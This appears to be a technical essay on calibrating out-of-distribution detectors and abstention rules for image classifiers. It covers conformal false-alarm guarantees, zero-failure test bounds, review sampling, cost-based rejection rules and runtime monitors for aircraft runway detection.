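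Systems that check repeatedly need a false-alarm guarantee that covers the whole run. If a robot's monitor had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent checks, it would raise at least one in more than 99% of successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore calibrates on complete successful runs and lets the threshold vary over time, which bounds the share of successful runs with any false alarm.

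### Controlling the share of false flags

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 12% of the hypothetical operator's flags are correct. Bates and colleagues show how to limit the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of flagged cases that are actually familiar. The operator collects a batch of m p-values and chooses a limit a for this rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most a × k/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values.

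The invented detector is too weak for this procedure. With 999 calibration images, no p-value can be below 1/1,000. If a day's 10,000 cases form one batch and a is 10%, the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 100 cases have p-values of 1/1,000. On average, about ten familiar cases would have p-values that low, so about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar cases would have to score higher than every calibration image. The detector catches only 70 of them at its present, much looser threshold, so on most days it would flag nothing.

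Hennhöfer and Preisach show that a better detector does not always help. With 1,000 calibration images, 1,000 cases in the batch and a at 10%, even a detector that separated the two groups perfectly would find on average only 3% of the anomalies if there were five, but all of them if there were ten. A larger calibration set fixes this, and the operator can work that out without any unfamiliar data.

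Once the calibration set is large enough, the score still has to detect out-of-distribution inputs at very low false-alarm rates. If a detector correctly flags 70 inputs a day, it can raise only about eight false alarms a day, a rate of 0.08%, for 90% of its flags to be correct. AUROC gives little information about performance at such low rates. In simulations by Hennhöfer and Preisach, scores with the same AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found.

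### Why misses have no such guarantee

The counting argument holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images. An unfamiliar image is not, so its score can fall anywhere in the ranking. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the 5% guarantee and miss 95% of unfamiliar cases. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that a rule that never flags anything also controls false discoveries at every level.

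*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) makes the same division between choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate, which requires only familiar data, and weighing that rate against the miss rate, which requires unfamiliar data. An operator with a sample of screenshots could apply the counting argument to them and set a threshold that misses, for example, at most 10% of screenshots. The guarantee would cover only future screenshots exchangeable with the sample.

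Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much it helps to choose a threshold using examples of the threat the monitor will face. They built 24 monitors by combining three image datasets, two networks and four scores, and tested each against nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and deliberate attacks. The monitors had to reject the classifier's wrong answers, whether or not the image was unfamiliar. For each monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold separately on four sets of data: familiar images alone, familiar images with the tested threat, familiar images with the other eight threats, and familiar images with all nine.

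Tuning with the tested threat worked best. Adding the other eight diluted its effect so much that it no longer mattered whether the tested threat was in the set. For an operator who does not know what is coming, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone, which is possible because the classifier gets some of them wrong. They also recommend choosing the threshold that maximises the geometric mean

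√(share of wrong answers rejected × share of right answers accepted)

This threshold did better on balanced measures of performance than the usual one, which accepts 95% of correct answers. F1, another common measure, is sensitive to how many wrong answers the tuning set contains, and in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every image.

The study used older scores and small images, but Lee and Kang's later results support the same conclusion. A single tuned constant generalized to new sources far better than a fitted detector, which suggests that unfamiliar examples do the least harm when the operator uses them to make very few choices.

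### When the familiar images change

A threshold can be wrong from the first day if it is calibrated on training data. Balachandran calibrated detectors this way in 96 settings, aiming for false alarms on 10% of familiar inputs, and measured 19.4% on familiar inputs outside the training set. Calibrating on held-out data from the same source as the test data gave 10.0%. If calibrating on training data raised the rate by the same ratio, an operator aiming for 5% would get nearly 10%, or about 960 false alarms a day instead of 495.

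If the operator knows how the mix of familiar images has changed, weights can correct the p-value. *ConfHit* (2026) sets out the formula, which Jin and Candès developed for outlier detection. The weight w(x) is the ratio of how common an image like x is in use to how common it was in calibration:

p_w(x) = [w(x) + total weight of calibration images that score at least as high as x] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration images]

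Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images show daylight and 100 show night, but half of the familiar images the detector now receives show night. Each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daylight image a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If 10 daylight and 20 night calibration images score at least as high as a new night image, the new image's ordinary p-value is 31/1,001, or 3.1%, and the detector would flag it at the 5% level. With the weights, the p-value rises to (5 + 5.6 + 100)/1,005, or 11%, so the detector accepts the image.

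Weights cannot make up for kinds of images that are missing from the calibration set, such as night images. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the condition that any familiar input that can occur in use must also have been possible in calibration.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (November 2026) adds that the guarantee depends on two premises that nobody can fully verify: that the weights are correct, and that only the mix of inputs has changed. A small labelled sample from the new conditions allows a partial check. If both premises hold, the sample's scores should have the same distribution as the weighted calibration scores, and the paper gives a test for whether the two differ by more than chance. For a detector, the sample would be recent images that people have confirmed as familiar. A large difference shows that at least one premise is false,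 but a small one doesn't prove that both are true.

Balachandran's own method needs no labels. It estimates an upper limit on the share of unfamiliar inputs, then sets the threshold on the incoming stream. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, it kept the average false-alarm rate at 4.2% across 1,695 tests with drift, but this lowered the median catch rate to 67% of the rate with an ideal threshold.

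Letting a detector learn from its own decisions is riskier. Some detectors store the inputs they judge most unfamiliar and compare later inputs with them. While only familiar inputs are arriving, such a detector stores the oddest of these, and similar inputs then look unfamiliar and enter the store too. Balachandran tested this with unfamiliar inputs that made up 1% of the total and arrived in bursts. Familiar inputs soon made up more than 90% of the store in a typical run, and AUROC fell in all 96 settings. Judging each candidate against a fixed set of familiar data, instead of against the store, prevented the collapse.

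Another approach, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the level after every outcome. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict whether a small race car will collide with something. If δ is the target error rate, δ_t the current level and e_t equals 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, then

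δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

An error makes the next prediction more cautious, and a success makes it slightly less so. Over T steps, the average error rate differs from the target by at most (max(δ_1, 1 − δ_1) + γ)/(Tγ), however the inputs change. With a target and starting level of 5% and γ at 0.01, this bound is about one percentage point after 10,000 steps. The guarantee covers the long-run average, so errors may still cluster when conditions change. It also requires feedback on whether each prediction was right. A prediction of a car's path can soon be checked against the path it took, but the operator of the invented classifier learns which accepted images were unfamiliar only if someone looks at them.

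### What a clean test shows

Suppose the operator tests the detector on 300 blank frames from faulty cameras and it flags every one. The miss rate for blank frames need not be zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound U at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

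For n = 300, the bound U is 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3/n, the rule of three. The bound applies to blank frames, not to screenshots.

An operator can also apply the formula to kinds of novelty. If the detector passes the test for each of 20 kinds, U is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%, so it could still fail on about one kind in seven. This bound holds only if the 20 were drawn at random from the kinds that will occur in deployment. In practice, a developer tests the kinds that came to mind or were easy to collect, and the formula gives no bound for such a list.

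Every miss raises the number of tests required. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems that learn by trial and error, lists how many are needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The operator has to fix the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough will pass a bad detector more often than the stated confidence allows.

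Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests of whether AI models produce harmful answers. Finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, which is useful for common harms. But it is nearly useless for telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because that result is 77% as likely under the first as under the second. Kaur adds that, whatever the sample size, the test inputs have to represent those in use, and success on them has to carry over to inputs outside the test.

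The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one faulty camera may amount to little more than one test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reviews how AI developers report results of zero or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while one Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly in the formula, and a reported "0%" can't be used at all without the number of tests.

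Very low failure rates are out of reach for this kind of testing. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems statistically, and their example is a vision system for emergency braking with a failure rate of 10^-9, a figure they take from aviation. They suggest calculating the number of tests for 99% confidence from Hoeffding's inequality, but they do not give the result. For a rate p and n clean tests, the inequality gives

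probability of a clean result ≤ exp(−2np²)

Setting this to 1% gives n = ln(100)/(2p²), or about 2.3 × 10^18 tests. The exact formula needs far fewer, but still about 4.6 billion:

| Claim | Clean tests, exact formula | Clean tests, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1%, 95% confidence | 299 | about 15,000 |
| Below 0.1%, 95% confidence | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| Below 10^-9, 99% confidence | about 4.6 billion | about 2.3 × 10^18 |

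Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more tests because it allows for results that vary as much as possible, while the results of a test that almost never fails hardly vary. The invented classifier receives 100 unfamiliar cases a day, so it would take about 126,000 years to receive 4.6 billion. The aviation figure is also a rate per hour of operation, whereas the formulas count tests, and a camera system makes many decisions in an hour. Levy and Perl state that their certificate does not cover out-of-distribution behaviour, so even a successful certificate would not bound the detector's misses.

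The chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with the number of bounds. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted chance of error among them. An operator who wants 95% confidence that all four bounds hold would compute each at 98.75%, and 300 tests without an error would then bound the error rate at 1.5% instead of 1%.

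### Checks in operation

Tests before deployment cover only the kinds of unfamiliar case that someone has listed. To find other kinds, people have to review cases that the detector accepted. In the invented example, the detector accepts 9,435 cases a day, including 30 misses, so reviewers who check a random 1,000 will find about three. The operator can then conclude with 95% confidence that between about 6 and 82 unfamiliar cases get through each day. Since the detector catches 70 a day, its miss rate could be anywhere from 8% to 54%. In a week of such reviews, reviewers would find about 22 misses, which would narrow the range to between 19 and 45 a day. If they found none in one day's review, as many as 28 a day could still be getting through.

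The sample has to be random. Reviewing only the cases just below the threshold would probably find more misses per hour, but it would overlook unfamiliar images with ordinary scores, such as those from new classes that closely resemble the listed ones.

Misses are so rare that reviewers' mistakes matter too. If reviewers wrongly called 0.3% of familiar images unfamiliar, they would report about three false misses in every 1,000 images, as many as the real ones. A second person should therefore check each suspected miss. For vehicle failures of uncertain type, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cautiously calculates the confidence for every possible reading of the records and keeps the lowest. Following the same approach, the classifier's operator would count any image still in doubt as a miss.

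Scores and flags can also reveal a change without labels. The invented detector raises 565 flags on an average day, and if cases are independent, about 95% of days should have between 520 and 610. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time spans to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. To detect slow changes, the operator can compare each month's scores with those of the calibration set, since comparing them only with the previous month's would hide the drift.

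A rise in flags can come from changes in familiar images or from the arrival of unfamiliar ones, so people have to inspect some of the flagged cases to find out which before anyone moves the threshold. A new kind of image that gets the same scores as familiar ones won't much change the number of flags or the distribution of scores, so only the random review can find it.

Some events should start a new validation:

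- Someone changes the network, the detector, the class list or the source of the images.
- The number of flags stays outside its normal range for several days.
- A reviewer finds a kind of unfamiliar image that no test included.
- The reviews imply more misses than the test results allow.

Levy and Perl likewise require a new certificate after any material change to the system or its domain. The old evidence may still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that has operated without failure in one area and moves to a similar one. The method combines evidence from the new area with evidence from the old area, which is given less weight, and assumes the least favourable starting beliefs consistent with what the assessor is prepared to state. In a much simplified version, 3,000 clean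 tests from the old area at a weight of one tenth would count as 300. The weight represents how similar the two areas are, so an assessor who overestimates the similarity will overestimate safety.

### Updating a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough to use, in which evidence supports each claim. Developers usually write it before deployment. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update it from operating data. They divide the confidence in a claim into three parts that add up to one. With r successes, s failures and a constant W, usually 2,

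belief = r/(r + s + W), disbelief = s/(r + s + W), uncertainty = W/(r + s + W)

The example is a detector of traffic cones around roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The method then checks simulated driving ten video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half the cones in a frame. Ten frames without a violation raise confidence slightly, while a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief.

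Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from ordinary statistics. If ten frames containing one violation were added to the 2,440 test results, the success rate would fall from 95.66% to 95.63%, and nobody would react. Their rule makes violations visible, but the resulting number no longer estimates the failure rate and cannot replace a bound. They suggest acting only when a drop persists over a minimum amount of evidence, so that the system does not switch back and forth. The method also relies on knowing where the cones are, which the simulator supplies. The operator of a real detector would need reviewers or a second sensor to get this information.

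Pooled operating data can hide a dangerous situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep separate records for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. They tested an object detector on driving photographs, and it found 65% of the people both overall and in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, and the method estimated a detection rate of 25% for this situation. With so few cases, the estimate depends noticeably on the starting assumption. Changing that assumption from pessimistic to optimistic raised the estimate from 22% to 28%, but hardly changed the figure for clear daylight. Several of the 22 people may also have appeared in the same photograph, which would make the evidence even weaker than the count suggests.

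Separate records are reliable only if each result is assigned to the right situation. When Herd, Kelly and Trapp deliberately assigned some clear-daylight results to the fog record, the estimate for fog rose visibly, even when the share was small. The equivalent for the invented classifier would be a separate record for each camera and each kind of unfamiliar image, with the number of reviewed cases beside every rate.

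### A statement of limits

The operator can summarize the results for anyone who relies on the detector. In this invented example, the tests of the three kinds from the earlier protocol had the miss rates already given. The bounds come from the zero-failure formula's general version, which allows for misses.

> This statement covers the current network, its 20 classes, and the detector at its current threshold. The operator set the threshold on 999 familiar images from last month's intake, none of which the network had trained on. The detector flags about 5% of familiar images, and the rate is below 6.2% with 95% confidence. The operator also tested four kinds of unfamiliar image. The detector missed 40 of 400 images of unrelated subjects from four sources (a miss rate below 13%), 40 of 200 screenshots from four sources (below 26%), 420 of 500 images from new classes close to the listed ones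 (below 87%), and none of 300 blank frames from faulty cameras (below 1%). Each upper bound has 95% confidence on its own, and all four together have at least 80%. The tests on new classes used networks retrained without those classes, and users should assume that the detector does not catch such images. In a random review of 1,000 accepted images, two people agreed that three were unfamiliar, which implies between 6 and 82 misses a day with 95% confidence. These figures assume that the test images were independent and resemble those in use, that the labels are correct, and that familiar images have not changed since last month. The miss rate is unknown for every other kind of image, for new classes that resemble a listed class more closely than the tested ones did, and for images that someone has altered to deceive the detector. The operator does not know how often such images will arrive.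 The statement lapses if the network, the detector, the class list or the cameras change, if daily flags stay outside the range of 520 to 610, or if a review finds a kind of image not listed here.

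## When to abstain, and how to tell whether it helps

The operator's statement gives error rates at one threshold, which flags 5% of familiar images, but it does not show that 5% is the right rate. A hospital and a photo app could rightly choose very different thresholds for the same detector, because wrong answers and unnecessary reviews have different consequences for each. A rule for abstaining has to start from these consequences. It also has to cover familiar images that are hard to classify, since those errors can do harm too.

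### From costs to a rule

Suppose that every input is familiar, that a wrong answer costs E, and that abstaining leads to a review, which costs A. If the classifier gives its answer an accurate probability p of being right, answering costs E × (1 − p) on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

1 − p > A/E

Under Chow's rule (C. K. Chow, 1970), if a wrong answer is six times as bad as a review, the system should abstain whenever its confidence is below 5/6, or 83%.

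Unfamiliar inputs add another cost. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, look for the rule that minimises

(1 − c_in − c_out) × Pr(familiar input accepted and wrongly labelled) + c_in × Pr(familiar input rejected) + c_out × Pr(unfamiliar input accepted)

Here c_in is the weight on rejecting a familiar input, and c_out is the weight on accepting an unfamiliar one. The first two probabilities are shares of familiar inputs, and the third is a share of unfamiliar inputs. Rejecting an unfamiliar input carries no penalty.

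The best rule can be worked out one input at a time. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar data at an input x. Rejecting x adds c_in × p_in(x) to the total. Accepting it adds (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) × p_in(x) for a possible wrong label, and c_out × p_out(x) for the possibility that x is unfamiliar. Dividing by p_in(x) shows that the system should abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

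It should also abstain on any input that never occurs in familiar data.

With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3, the chance of a wrong label contributes 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 for an image that the classifier labels with 97% confidence. If the density ratio p_out/p_in is 0.5, the second term adds 0.15. The total of 0.168 exceeds 0.1, so the system abstains. If the ratio is 0.1, the total is 0.048 and the system answers. At this confidence, the decision changes at a ratio of about 0.27.

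When c_out = 0, the combined rule becomes Chow's rule. When c_in + c_out = 1, it no longer depends on the confidence, only on the density ratio, as in the Neyman–Pearson test that Zhang and Wischik described.

The weights are hard to interpret because they also contain the share π of unfamiliar inputs. In the operator's own terms, with M as the extra cost of accepting an unfamiliar case instead of rejecting it, the rule is to abstain when

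E × (1 − p) + M × [π/(1 − π)] × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > A

In the invented stream, where π is 1%, the weights of 0.1 and 0.3 correspond to A = 1, E = 6 and M = 297. An image with a density ratio of 0.5 has only about a 0.5% chance of being unfamiliar, but the system rejects it because a miss counts as much as nearly 300 reviews. If a miss counted only as much as six reviews, like any other wrong answer, the system should accept the same image. At 97% confidence, it would then abstain only for ratios above 13.5.

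### Why confidence alone can reject the wrong inputs

A common shortcut is to apply Chow's rule to every input and hope that unfamiliar ones get low confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that unfamiliar inputs often do, but this is not guaranteed.

Suppose a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs also receives images of foxes. One image has a 90% chance of showing a fox, 9% of showing a dog and 1% of showing a cat. The classifier has no class for foxes, so even a perfectly trained one splits all the probability between dog and cat in the same 9-to-1 ratio and reports "dog" with 90% confidence. A second image certainly shows no fox and has a 70% chance of showing a dog, so the classifier reports "dog" with 70% confidence. If the system abstains below 80% confidence, it rejects the second answer, which has a 70% chance of being right, and accepts the first, which has a 9% chance.

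When one class is missing from training,

confidence = (true probability of the likeliest listed class) / (1 − probability of the missing class)

so a high confidence can come from a small denominator. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that if only the density ratio matters, the best rule in this setting rejects an image when its confidence is above a threshold, which varies from image to image. In their extreme example, all the listed classes are equally likely. With ten listed classes the confidence is then 10% whether the missing class has a probability of 1% or 99%, so no threshold on confidence can tell the two situations apart.

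The combined rule needs a density ratio that nobody can observe, so Narasimhan and colleagues substituted an ordinary detector score. They tested the result on ImageNet with eight collections of unfamiliar images, measuring the loss from errors among accepted images, averaged over all rates of abstention. With the better of two detector scores, the combined rule had a lower loss than confidence alone on five collections and a higher loss on the other three. The loss fell from 0.241 to 0.145 for celebrity faces but rose from 0.325 to 0.378 for ImageNet-O. A correct formula can therefore make decisions worse if the detector score is a poor substitute for the ratio.

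### Learning the rule from deployment data

In *SCOD* (selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data), Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove that no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can be guaranteed to find a rule close to the best candidate for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. The theorem applies to any set of candidate rules that offers at least two ways of choosing which inputs to accept. Like the general impossibility theorems, it leaves room for methods that make assumptions about the unfamiliar data or collect some.

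Franc and colleagues propose to collect it from deployment, without labels. The operator records a sample of incoming inputs, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar ones, and trains a second classifier to tell this sample from the familiar training data. Its output gives an estimate of the ratio between the density m(x) of the mixture and p_in(x). Since the mixture contains a share π of unfamiliar inputs,

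p_out(x)/p_in(x) = [m(x)/p_in(x) − (1 − π)] / π

If half the mixture is unfamiliar and an image is 1.5 times as common in the mixture as in the familiar data, the density ratio of unfamiliar to familiar data for that image is (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2. The method estimates the mixture proportion π from the same data. This requires assuming that no part of the unfamiliar data is distributed exactly like the familiar data, because the method couldn't distinguish such a part from familiar data.

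Franc and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which images to accept, using ImageNet as the familiar data and five other collections as the unfamiliar data. Their measure gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of unfamiliar images accepted, averaged over all levels of acceptance. Lower scores are better. Confidence alone scored between 9.4% and 17.5%, the estimated density ratio alone between 12.7% and 16.7%, and the two together between 4.2% and 7.4%. These results support the claim that a good rule needs both.

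An operator should expect less than this test showed, because half the test mixture was unfamiliar, compared with 1% in the invented stream, and the density ratio is much harder to estimate when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If the second classifier trains on equally large samples and gives an image a 50% chance of coming from the stream, the ratio is 1. At π = 1%, an output of 50.25% would make the ratio 2, so a tiny error in the output can reverse the decision.

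The unfamiliar images in the mixture also came from the collections that the researchers then tested on, as in Lee and Kang's "within" protocol. Narasimhan and colleagues tried a similar method on CIFAR-100, taking the mixture's unfamiliar images either from the test collections or from different ones. When the collections differed, the rule learned from the mixture often did worse than one built from an ordinary detector score. A recording from the operator's own stream matches current conditions by design, but it can't include kinds of input that first appear after it is made.

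### When the share, the costs or the reviewers are uncertain

An operator who does not know π can avoid using it. Franc and colleagues require the system to accept at least a share t of familiar inputs, and then minimise a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted familiar inputs and the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted. With α as the weight on unfamiliar inputs, the best rule ranks inputs by

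(1 − p) + [α × t/(1 − α)] × p_out(x)/p_in(x)

and rejects those above a threshold. The formula does not contain π, and the operator can set the threshold with familiar images alone. But someone still has to choose α, which expresses how bad it is to accept unfamiliar inputs compared with mislabelling familiar ones.

If the operator is also unsure how bad a miss is compared with a review, they can calculate how bad it would have to be to justify using the detector. At its present threshold, the invented detector requires about eight reviews for every unfamiliar case it catches. The figure would be 1.6 if one input in ten were unfamiliar, and about 72 if one in 1,000 were.

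If accepting an unfamiliar case is as bad as having to do 100 extra reviews, the detector is worth running at all three shares of unfamiliar cases, so the operator doesn't need to know which share is right. If it is only as bad as five extra reviews, the detector is worth running only when unfamiliar cases are common, so it is worth labelling a random sample to estimate their share. These calculations leave out the errors on familiar cases that the flags also prevent. They also assume that reviewers decide every flagged case correctly, although being sent a flagged case can affect how people decide it.

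Sometimes the limit is the number of reviewers. Narasimhan and colleagues also treat this case, with a cap on the total share of inputs that the system may reject. The cost of a review then no longer sets the cut-off. The system should rank cases by the expected harm of answering and pass on as many as the reviewers can take. With q as the probability that a case is unfamiliar and H as the harm of accepting an unfamiliar case,

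expected harm = (1 − q) × E × (1 − p) + q × H

Suppose E = 6 and H = 300. An image with 97% confidence and a 0.5% chance of being unfamiliar has an expected harm of about 1.7, while a familiar image with 75% confidence has an expected harm of 1.5. The more confident answer therefore goes to the reviewers first. If H were only 60, the first image's expected harm would be about 0.5, and the familiar image would go first.

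A cap on flags works poorly when many unfamiliar cases arrive at once. Suppose the reviewers can take 200 cases a day and the unfamiliar share rises from 1% to 10%. At least 800 of the day's 1,000 unfamiliar cases will then get an ordinary answer. If the operator instead fixes the share of familiar cases accepted at 95%, the flags rise from 565 to 1,150, roughly doubling the reviewers' workload. Franc and colleagues prefer to fix familiar acceptance because the unfamiliar share is usually unknown and often changes. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may still need the cap, along with a plan for days when the cap is too low.

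### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe the effect of an abstention rule. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. Suppose the invented classifier mislabels 4% of familiar cases, or 396 a day. It also gets all 100 unfamiliar cases wrong, which makes 496 errors in 10,000 cases, a risk of 5.0% at full coverage. Suppose also that 95 of the detector's 495 false alarms fall on cases the classifier would have got wrong. The system then decides 9,435 cases and gets 331 of them wrong (301 familiar and 30 unfamiliar), so the selective risk is 3.5% at 94% coverage.

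Repeating this for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve should fall as the system abstains more, but it can rise. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the cases in any band of confidence are no more accurate than all the cases above that band combined. For example, if 1,000 cases with confidence between 80% and 90% are right 88% of the time, and 1,000 with higher confidence are right 85% of the time, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% lowers the accuracy of accepted cases from 86.5% to 85%. Unfamiliar images that receive high confidence, like the fox, can cause such an inversion.

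Doku finds that how well a confidence measure guides abstention depends on the type of uncertainty. For predictions of film ratings, the number of past observations is a natural measure and works well when the main problem is a lack of data on new users or films. When tastes had changed over time, abstaining by this measure broke the rising pattern three times, as often as abstaining at random, because a long history of ratings can stop reflecting what someone likes. Measures based on recent data or on disagreement within an ensemble reduced the breaks to one or two. An operator can check for these breaks on labelled data before choosing a threshold, but the data need to be recent.

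Researchers often condense the curve into the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Doku cites a 2024 critique by Traub and colleagues that favours such summaries over many thresholds to results at a single one. But the area has problems of its own. For a classifier with error rate e whose confidence ranks every error below every correct answer,

area = e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

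At an error rate of 10%, this gives an area of 0.5%. A classifier with a 0.5% error rate and confidence scores no better than random has the same area. At full coverage, the first classifier makes twenty times as many errors as the second. At 90% coverage, the first makes no errors, while the second still errs on 0.5% of the cases it accepts.

The area also weights every level of coverage equally, but an operator who can send at most 10% of cases to reviewers will use only the part of the curve above 90% coverage. Unlike AUROC, the area depends on the mix of cases in the test. Narasimhan and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images in their main tests, so at full coverage even a classifier that was perfect on familiar images would be wrong half the time, compared with 1% of the time in the invented stream. An operator learns more from the selective risk at the two or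 three levels of coverage that the reviewers could support, measured on the mix of cases that the system receives.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

Selective risk counts a wrong answer as an error whether or not the input was familiar. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that researchers should judge every monitor (any component that accepts or rejects a model's answers) this way. It defines a model's scope as the inputs the model gets right, and calls rejecting all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. The paper considers detecting unfamiliar inputs a poor proxy for this task.

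One reason is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. In the paper's example, a network labels 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. As the images become brighter, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any line between familiar and unfamiliar brightness is arbitrary, but each answer is either right or wrong, so the decision to abstain can depend on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a review. If a wrong answer is as bad as six reviews, Chow's rule requires an accuracy of at least 83%, so a system that knew only the brightness should abstain once accuracy falls to 80.4%. If a wrong answer is as bad as four reviews, the required accuracy is 75%, so the system should still answer at 80.4% but abstain at 55.2% and below.

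The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. The paper compared six monitors on 27 unfamiliar datasets with two networks, once by how well they separated unfamiliar from familiar inputs and once by how well they separated wrong from right answers. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them, caught the largest share of wrong answers but not of unfamiliar inputs.

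The argument also suggests fitting monitors only to training images that the network classifies correctly. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 learns to treat those 127 as safe. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its rejections that were justified.

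For the invented classifier, the two tests could favour different monitors. Compare the detector with a simple threshold on confidence that also flags 565 cases a day, using invented figures for what it catches:

| Monitor | Unfamiliar cases stopped | Familiar errors stopped | Correct answers rejected | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 70 | 95 | 400 | 331 |
| Confidence threshold | 30 | 250 | 285 | 216 |

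The detector is much better at catching unfamiliar cases, but the confidence threshold lets through far fewer errors overall. The detector lets through 155 more errors on familiar cases and 40 fewer on unfamiliar ones than the threshold does, so it is preferable only if an error on an unfamiliar case does more than about 3.9 times as much harm as one on a familiar case. Counting all errors equally assumes that they do the same harm, which may be wrong if, say, the unfamiliar cases are a new disease and the errors on familiar cases are mix-ups between two similar rashes.

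A defender of out-of-distribution detection can reply that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. If the network labels a glaringly bright image correctly, it may have guessed, and a monitor should not lose credit for rejecting a guess. (The issue arises only with changes of appearance, not with new classes.)

With enough test images, however, luck averages out. If a monitor accepts the brightest images and the network labels 37.9% of them correctly, the test counts those as successes and the other 62.1% as errors. The reply is stronger when the test is small or differs from deployment. For instance, a network that recognises ships by the water around them may label every ship in a test of foggy harbours correctly and then fail on ships in dry dock. Counting correct answers in the harbour test would not reveal the problem, so an operator has some reason to distrust correct answers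 under conditions that the tests covered poorly.

### Safety gain, remaining hazard and lost availability

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply this way of judging monitors to aircraft landings. They use three measures, each a share of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer.
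- Remaining hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer.
- Lost availability is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects its answer.

The first two add up to the model's error rate. For the invented detector they are 1.65% and 3.31%, and lost availability is 4%.

The model in the study finds the runway in a camera image. The researchers trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. One of three monitors compared the aircraft's position and angles with the range for a normal approach. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected images whose brightness, colour saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training data. The out-of-model-scope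 monitor drew boxes around the values of the network's internal features for correct detections, much like Outside-the-Box.

The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Lost availability | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Flight position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
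| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

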